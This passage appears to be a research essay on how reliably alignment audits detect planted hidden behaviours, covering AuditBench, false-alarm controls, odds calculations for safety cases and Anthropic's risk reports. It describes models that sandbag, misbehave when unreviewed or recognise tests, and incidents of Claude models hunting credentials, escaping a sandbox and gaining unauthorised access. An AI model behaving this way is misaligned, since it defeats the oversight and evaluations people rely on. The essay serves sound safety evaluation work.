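The first is an agent that submits ten guesses without contacting the model. It already knows from its instructions that somebody planted a specific misaligned behaviour, and several of the 14 are standard worries in AI safety, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and cheating on tests. A fixed list that matched five of the 14 would succeed 35.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 35.5 per cent for the agent with chat. The real figure may be much lower, because the judge is told to reject vague descriptions. Even the agent with chat got credit for deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs, although sycophancy would be on most people's list. Until someone measures how often blind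 guessing succeeds, we don't know how much of the 35.5 per cent comes from investigating, or whether the 22.3 per cent with honesty steering is any better than guessing.

Blind guessing matters less when comparing tools, since the agent can guess no matter which tool it has. The right control for these comparisons is a tool with the same format but the wrong content. The SAE's list for each model is fixed, so researchers could give the agent the list from a model with a different behaviour, or a random set of latents that passes the same filters. If the agent did as well with the wrong list, the benefit would come from having any list of topics to explore.

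This control is especially important for the SAE's success on AI regulation. The SAE's list comes from 50 prompts designed to make a model reveal secrets, one of which begins "You're being interviewed by an AI safety researcher." Latents for AI oversight might well be active on such prompts in any model. If so, every model's list would point towards AI policy, and the SAE would appear to succeed on the one model where that was correct. For honesty steering, the matching control is a random direction of the same strength, which would show whether the loss comes from the honesty direction or just from reading two versions of every reply.

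The third control is a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the original Llama shows each behaviour, but did not have the agent audit it. They repeatedly tell the agent that there is a flaw, so it can't conclude that there is none. The benchmark therefore measures how often the agent can name a flaw known to exist, but not how often it would report one in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses also hides false alarms. If every list is full and at most one entry is right, fewer than 4 per cent of the entries describe the planted behaviour. Some of the others may be real quirks of Llama, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not try to remove. When Madras and colleagues tested the same kind of agent on other tasks, between a quarter and a half of its reported findings were false.

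Success rates can mean very little without clean models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models that misbehave only when the prompt indicates that nobody will review their answers, and five matching models that never do. They then tried ten known ways of making a model give itself away, taking 100 responses from each model. A judge decided that a response showed the hidden behaviour about as often for the clean models as for the flawed ones. An auditor who saw only the flawed models would have counted all those responses as detections. (Kane and colleagues call the rates indistinguishable. With 100 responses per model, the interval for a single comparison can extend 14 points either side, so moderate differences are possible.)

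Their own method fine-tunes a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. Flawed models learned faster than clean ones. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were made from. But Kane and colleagues had selected those seven for showing their behaviour clearly, and the original Qwen3-14B had no comparable training. A better control would be a copy trained in the same way on harmless material, because the training itself may change how a model learns.

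*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to a false-alarm rate. The team used hundreds of models with known flaws to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. When the add-on was applied to models that deliberately underperform in tests, 33.0 per cent of responses mentioned deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8 per cent of responses from AuditBench models that don't behave this way. The first figure is far less impressive given the second, and it comes from only two models. In AuditBench's main test, the add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool. With 14 behaviours, a 6-point lead would not be significant even if the two tools' success rates had a correlation of 0.9.

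### Different answers from other audits

Before AuditBench, the best-known evidence came from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Human teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate of teams auditing this model is 19 to 99 per cent. The game shows that such an audit can succeed, but with only one hidden objective, it can't show how often audits would find other flaws. Participants also can't repeat the game once they know the objective.

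In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13 per cent of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. At a 13 per cent success rate, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43 per cent of the time, so extra attempts alone can produce a gain of that size. Any comparison of tools therefore has to allow each tool the same number of attempts.

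In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) found that the value of white-box tools depends on the behaviour. They audited 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An agent investigated each model three times with chat alone and three times with each of three white-box tools (an SAE, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens). A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

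Wang and colleagues paired the results by model, subtracting the chat-only score from the score with the tool, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. All three tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the score on the age bias by 0.21. In one audit, a steered reply included a made-up prescription for lithium, and the agent pursued the theory that the model was biased towards lithium for the whole run, without ever testing the patient's age. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same problem in AuditBench, where steered models output false reports of their own flaws and the agent investigated them.

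The tools also helped most with the biases that the agent could most easily find without them. The race bias was the easiest to find by chat alone, and models with this bias openly used the patient's race in their written reasoning for 79 per cent of their biased answers. The age bias was the hardest to find, and models with it openly used the patient's age for only 9 per cent. An auditor mainly wants white-box tools for cases like the age bias.

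However, this pattern is based on only three biases, so the sample size for claims about hidden biases in general is three. The 163 models are a reasonable sample for claims about how training affects the audit of a given bias, but 58 of them are weakened versions of other trained models and may behave much like them. The study improves on AuditBench by letting the agent answer that a model was clean, but every model the agent audited had a bias, so there is no false-alarm rate here either.

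*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt honesty-steering tool that applies the steering differently and uses new examples to find the honesty direction. On the AuditBench models taught through documents, the agent succeeded in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs with the new tool, 35 to 39 per cent with the original and 42 to 44 per cent without steering. Text completion with a helper did about as well as the new tool on those models, at 83 to 87 per cent. The rebuilt tool's results don't cover the models taught through conversations, where most tools fail.

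Honesty steering harmed the audit in AuditBench, helped with one medical bias and harmed another, and doubled the success rate after someone rebuilt it. These results are consistent if a tool's effect varies widely with the behaviour and the implementation. But they show that AuditBench's averages don't measure what steering or SAEs can do for an auditor. The averages would change with a different set of 14 behaviours, and a poor result may be due to one implementation of a tool.

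Results also depend on how the test models were trained. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues first reported about 37 per cent for chat alone. They later found that faulty training data had taught many of the models to invent replies from the user. They retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, which gave the current 35.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from an earlier collection and found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A tool can therefore do badly because poor training damaged the model it was tested on.

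In AuditBench, one SAE tool, which gave a fixed list of latents to a fairly small agent, did not noticeably improve the agent's search for these 14 behaviours, but sampling more text from the model did. That is a good reason to try black-box tools first. AuditBench did not test whether an SAE would help a stronger agent, or one that could choose its own prompts and compare the latents with a clean model's.

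## How strong an audit must be before a safety case relies on it

The best success rate in AuditBench is 58 per cent. That may be good enough for investigators who use an audit only to decide where to look next, but a developer who cites a clean audit as a reason to deploy a model needs a much better one.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk". It may argue that the model lacks the ability to cause some harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that developers can trust the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the first kind, about cyberattacks. Feature-based audits mainly bear on trust, because they look for hidden behaviour in models that may be capable of harm.

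Anthropic prefers the weaker term "risk report" to "safety case". In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explained that in other fields a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of experience with frequency statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The previous rating was "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The argument consists of eight claims. The most important for audits is Claim 3, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment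 assessment of them.

None of the eight claims is specifically about interpretability, which fits most naturally in the alignment assessment. Interpretability also had a supporting role in Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That report listed "exploratory" interpretability work alongside exercises with model organisms, under the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment.

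Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

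These views are consistent. A model that can't do much damage is fairly safe even if it has a hidden flaw, so METR could accept the conclusion without trusting the search for flaws. In drug-trial terms, the reviewers doubted the assessment's assay sensitivity. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

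Anthropic had made a bolder claim in April about an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argued in part that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Supporting that claim requires measuring the assessment's detection rate on models with known flaws.

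In developers' accounts of their models, feature evidence often comes from examining what was active inside a model after it misbehaved. For example, in some episodes where a model hunted for credentials and got around its sandbox, researchers found activity in features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. This may help explain the episodes, but how strongly it indicates misbehaviour depends on how often the same features are active in comparable harmless episodes. If they are active in 80 per cent of bad episodes and 5 per cent of harmless ones, seeing them multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 16. If they are active in 60 per cent of harmless ones, because any work with passwords activates them, the factor is only 1.3. Even a well-controlled finding about known misbehaviour does not show how often the same tools would miss misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

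### What a clean audit is worth

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that an audit reports a flaw if the model has one, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports one if the model has none. A flawed model gets a clean result with probability 1 − d and a sound model with probability 1 − f. A clean audit therefore multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by the likelihood ratio

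(1 − d) / (1 − f)

and an alarm multiplies them by d/f.

AuditBench had no clean models, so f is unknown. The table uses an assumed f of 5 per cent and uses AuditBench's success rates as detection rates. The starting chance that the model is flawed is set at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Detection rate | Clean audit multiplies odds by | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit | Alarm multiplies odds by |
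|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (chat alone) | 0.68 | 7.0% | 7.1 |
| 40.2% (chat alone, easiest models) | 0.63 | 6.5% | 8.0 |
| 46.9% (white-box tools, easiest models) | 0.56 | 5.8% | 9.4 |
| 58.0% (best black-box tool) | 0.44 | 4.7% | 11.6 |
| 90.5% | 0.10 | 1.1% | 18.1 |

Where white-box tools helped most, they lowered the chance of an undetected flaw by less than one percentage point. Even if that gain is real, it would hardly change a decision about deployment. An audit must detect flaws about 90 per cent of the time to cut those odds tenfold, and 99 per cent of the time to cut them a hundredfold.

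False alarms also affect the two columns of multipliers differently. They weaken the evidence from a clean result somewhat, but they can make an alarm almost uninformative. If the false-alarm rate were 30 per cent, a clean result from chat alone would multiply the odds by 0.92 instead of 0.68, while an alarm would multiply them by 1.2 instead of 7.1.

These figures probably overstate how well the audits work, because AuditBench's agent knew the model had a flaw. An auditor who may also conclude that the model has no flaw will sometimes stop too early.

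### How many planted flaws a test needs

If an audit finds all of 14 independent flaws, we can rule out only miss rates above about 19 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An audit with a 19 per cent miss rate would still find all 14 about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. In general, finding n independent flaws without a miss rules out a miss rate of u at this confidence level if (1 − u)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

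| Miss rate to rule out | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimum numbers of different flaws, not of models or runs. An audit with a true miss rate of 5 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29 flaws, so a developer who tests with 29 will usually fail to show that such an audit is good. The test must also use flaws that nobody used to tune the audit.

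The same calculation applies to clean models. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate f is below 5 per cent takes 59 clean models with no alarms. A rough estimate of f is enough when the audit is used to clear a model, because 1 − f changes little when f is small.

### Why repeating the audit doesn't solve the problem

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, generalises this calculation. An evaluation's "evidential ceiling", in Kaur's terms, is the most that a single result could change the odds, given a limit on how much testing is feasible. If a procedure elicits harm from a risky model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀, then n independent clean trials multiply the odds by

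[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

For a fixed list of prompts, each prompt is a trial. Suppose the risky model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable model to one in 2,000. A clean result, meaning no harmful answers, on 520 prompts then multiplies the odds that the model is the risky one by 0.77. As harms get rarer, a clean result on the same prompts becomes weaker evidence.

An expert who adapts to the model's replies can provide much stronger evidence than the fixed prompts. If the expert's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 0.11. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to match that. But if the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of both, its failure is no evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur therefore considers attack success the wrong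 measure of an evaluation.

Six independent clean audits by chat alone would multiply the odds by 0.68⁶, or about 0.10, which is as good as one clean audit with a 90 per cent detection rate. Kaur warns that a hundred questions in one adaptive campaign count as a single trial, because each question depends on the answers before it. A true repetition has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

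For hidden flaws, even that isn't enough, because the flaw is the same in every repetition. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent seems to have found four of the 14 behaviours about 94 per cent of the time and the other ten about 12 per cent of the time. Six audits would almost never all miss one of the first four, but each of the other ten would be missed all six times with probability 0.88⁶, or 46 per cent. Averaged over the 14 behaviours, 33 per cent of flawed models would get six clean results, compared with 74 per cent of sound ones if false alarms are independent, so six clean results would multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.45 rather than 0.10.

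A model that recognises audits could make the dependence worse. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one policy once it infers that it is being tested, all the evidence depends on that policy, and adding tests can't solve the problem. An audit that reads activations might solve it, if the flaw is visible in the activations even when it isn't visible in the behaviour. This is the best argument for feature-based audits, and testing it requires planted flaws that behavioural tests miss.

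### Deriving the requirement from the decision

How good the audit has to be follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of deploying a flawed model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a sound one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when the odds of a flaw are at most 1/L. If the prior odds are O and the other evidence multiplies them by E, a clean audit has to multiply them by no more than

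1 / (L × O × E)

Kaur derives the same threshold without separating the other evidence from the prior.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially puts the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 10 per cent, that behavioural tests have since cut the odds to a quarter of their initial value, and that missing the flaw would be 200 times as bad as a needless delay.

1. Before the audit, the odds are 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, or 0.028.
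2. Deployment requires odds of at most 1/200, or 0.005.
3. A clean audit must therefore multiply the odds by 0.005/0.028, or 0.18.
4. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the miss rate can be at most 0.18 × 0.95, or 17 per cent, so the audit must detect 83 per cent of flaws.
5. Ruling out a higher miss rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 16 planted flaws without a miss.

An audit as good as AuditBench's best tool would leave the odds at 0.012, about two and a half times the limit. Even a perfect score on 14 behaviours would not quite meet that limit.

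The 95 per cent limit in step 5 is a safety margin, much like the one built into the FDA's fixed-margin method. A margin is reasonable here because errors in the assumptions are likely to be larger than the sampling error. A Bayesian could object that the step is too strict. Someone who began by treating all miss rates as equally plausible would, after 14 successes in 14 tries, expect the audit to miss about 1 flaw in 16, and would accept it.

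The requirement changes a great deal with the assumptions. In each row below, the other evidence still cuts the odds to a quarter.

| Prior chance of a flaw | Cost ratio L | Detection rate needed | Planted flaws without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | no audit needed | none |
| 1% | 200 | no audit needed | none |
| 10% | 200 | 83% | 16 |
| 30% | 200 | 95.6% | 67 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 98.3% | 174 |

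METR's reasoning resembles the first row. While a model's capabilities are limited, a missed flaw does less harm, and a developer can justify deploying the model without a good audit. Redwood Research likewise suggests that current assessments aren't critical, because deploying models at the level of Mythos seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If more capable models raise L from 20 to 2,000, the same developer goes from needing no audit to needing one far better than any in AuditBench.

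The factor E also depends on the assumption that the audit works as well on flaws that have survived the behavioural tests as on flaws in general. Suppose behavioural tests catch 75 of 100 flawed models and the audit catches 90, but the ten that the audit misses are all among the 25 that the tests missed. For a model that has passed the tests, the audit's detection rate is then 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.42, whereas the overall detection rate of 90 per cent would give 0.11. Developers should therefore measure detection on planted flaws that get past all the other evidence in the safety case.

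### A margin for replacing one audit with another

The same calculation gives a margin for a non-inferiority test. Suppose the developer already has an audit that detects 90 per cent of flaws and wants to replace it with a cheaper one based on features. In the worked example the new audit must detect at least 83 per cent, so the margin is 7 percentage points.

Heart and stroke trials usually require a new treatment to keep half of the old treatment's effect. That rule would give a very different answer here. An audit is worthless when its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, which is 5 per cent in this case, so the whole effect of the old audit (the counterpart of M1) is 85 percentage points. Keeping half of that effect would allow the detection rate to fall to 47.5 per cent, and a clean result would then multiply the odds by only 0.55.

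If both audits have a true detection rate of 90 per cent and their misses are unrelated, a team would need roughly 230 planted flaws for an 80 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority within a 7-point margin at the 5 per cent level. Testing both audits on the same flaws reduces this number if they mostly miss the same ones. For example, about 76 flaws are enough if the audits disagree on only 6 per cent of them.

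### Leads need much less

An audit that only guides investigators can be useful at a detection rate far below 83 per cent. Suppose investigators have 40 suspicions about a model, one of them correct, and the audit flags a correct suspicion 35.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 5 per cent of the time. On average it flags 2.3 suspicions. Checking those gives the investigators a 35.5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, about six times the 5.8 per cent chance they would have if they checked the same number at random.

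The false-alarm rate is decisive here. If the audit flagged 30 per cent of wrong suspicions, the investigators would have 12 suspicions to check, and choosing 12 at random would be nearly as good. For clearance, the same increase in false alarms would raise the required detection rate only from 83 to 87 per cent.

The evidence a developer should publish therefore depends on how the tool is used. If it is used to find leads, the developer should publish the share of flags that turn out to be right, compared with what investigators find in the same time without the tool. If it is used to clear a model, the developer should publish an upper limit on the miss rate. A study can establish the first without establishing the second. Investigators must not treat an empty list of leads as clearance, because the chat-only audit would produce an empty list for most flawed models.

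### From planted flaws to natural ones

All of these rates come from planted flaws, but a safety case concerns flaws that nobody planted. Applying the rates to those flaws requires an assumption like the constancy assumption in drug trials, which is that the old drug still works as well as it did in the old trials. Regulators can at least compare the patients in the old and new trials, but nobody has a representative collection of natural hidden flaws to compare with the planted ones.

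Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues warned that narrow training on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case a detection rate from a reference model that doesn't recognise tests will be too high. Anthropic lists greater awareness of evaluations and harder-to-find misalignment that appears only in certain contexts among the limitations of its risk report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also treats awareness of evaluations as a problem for its fixed tests. However, researchers trained many AuditBench models not to confess, and a natural flaw might come with no such training, which could make it easier to find.

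A developer can adjust the calculation for uncertainty about whether the audit detects natural flaws as often as planted ones. Let k be the detection rate for natural flaws divided by the rate for planted ones. In the worked example, the audit must detect 83 per cent of natural flaws. If k is 0.9, it must detect 92 per cent of planted flaws. If k is 0.8, it would have to detect 104 per cent, which is impossible, so no result on planted flaws could justify clearance. Anyone relying on the audit therefore has to argue that k is above 0.83.

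Natural incidents could provide some evidence about k, but there are few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search for transcripts with possible internet access covered about 141,000 and found three of the incidents. It missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic discovered only while assembling material for METR. For a second search, Anthropic started from 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

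Finding the four known incidents was a useful positive control for the second search, but it is a weak measure of the search's miss rate, because four successes in four tries are compatible with missing up to 53 per cent of incidents. The four were also alike, since all occurred in evaluations from the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them. The first search shows that an audit can also miss a flaw because it never receives the relevant data. Tests on planted flaws won't reveal this problem if researchers always give the audit the right model and data.

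People may not agree on what counts as a natural flaw. In one case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts criticism of a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back, in which it blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Researchers can't score an audit on cases like this until they agree on the right answer.

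A better test would use models whose natural flaws were discovered only after release. Auditors who didn't know about the flaws would examine those models along with others that had been in use for as long without a similar problem. The results would still be biased toward flaws that are eventually discovered, but they would give a first estimate of k.

### Whether to use numbers at all

One could argue that a number calculated from so many guesses is worse than no number, because it makes guesswork look like measurement. Barrett and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They calculated that to be 95 per cent confident in a fragment of a safety case with seven components, one must be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and a full safety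 case has many more components.

The result depends on the argument's structure. Every component in the fragment had to hold, and the calculation treated them as independent. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim have the opposite effect, because the claim can still hold if one of them fails. Barrett and colleagues recognise this and leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

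They also tried to make the probabilities less subjective by having language models act as a panel of experts who revise their estimates. Others can repeat this procedure exactly, unlike a private judgement. But the models may share mistaken assumptions, and their agreement can't replace a measured detection rate.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether training just taught it to game the benchmark. She concludes that safety standards can't develop while they depend on opaque judgement.

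Writing the numbers down also lets a critic who thinks natural flaws are much harder to find than planted ones replace k = 0.9 with k = 0.6 and see whether the decision changes. Verbal ratings are harder to check. Anthropic rated severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four grounds that individually supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This reasoning is legitimate if the grounds are independent. If each then cuts the odds to a third, together they cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But if all four would fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests, together they may cut the odds only to a third. Readers need to know which case the developer is assuming.

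Barrett and colleagues found that estimating confidence was hard but that trying to do so improved the safety case, partly by showing which doubts mattered most. In the worked example, the estimate shows that running the audit a few more times is nearly useless, while learning whether k is 0.7 or 0.95 would settle the matter. A developer can use the calculation without believing any single value of k. If the decision to deploy changes within the range of k that informed critics find plausible, the audit can still guide investigators, but it can't justify clearance.
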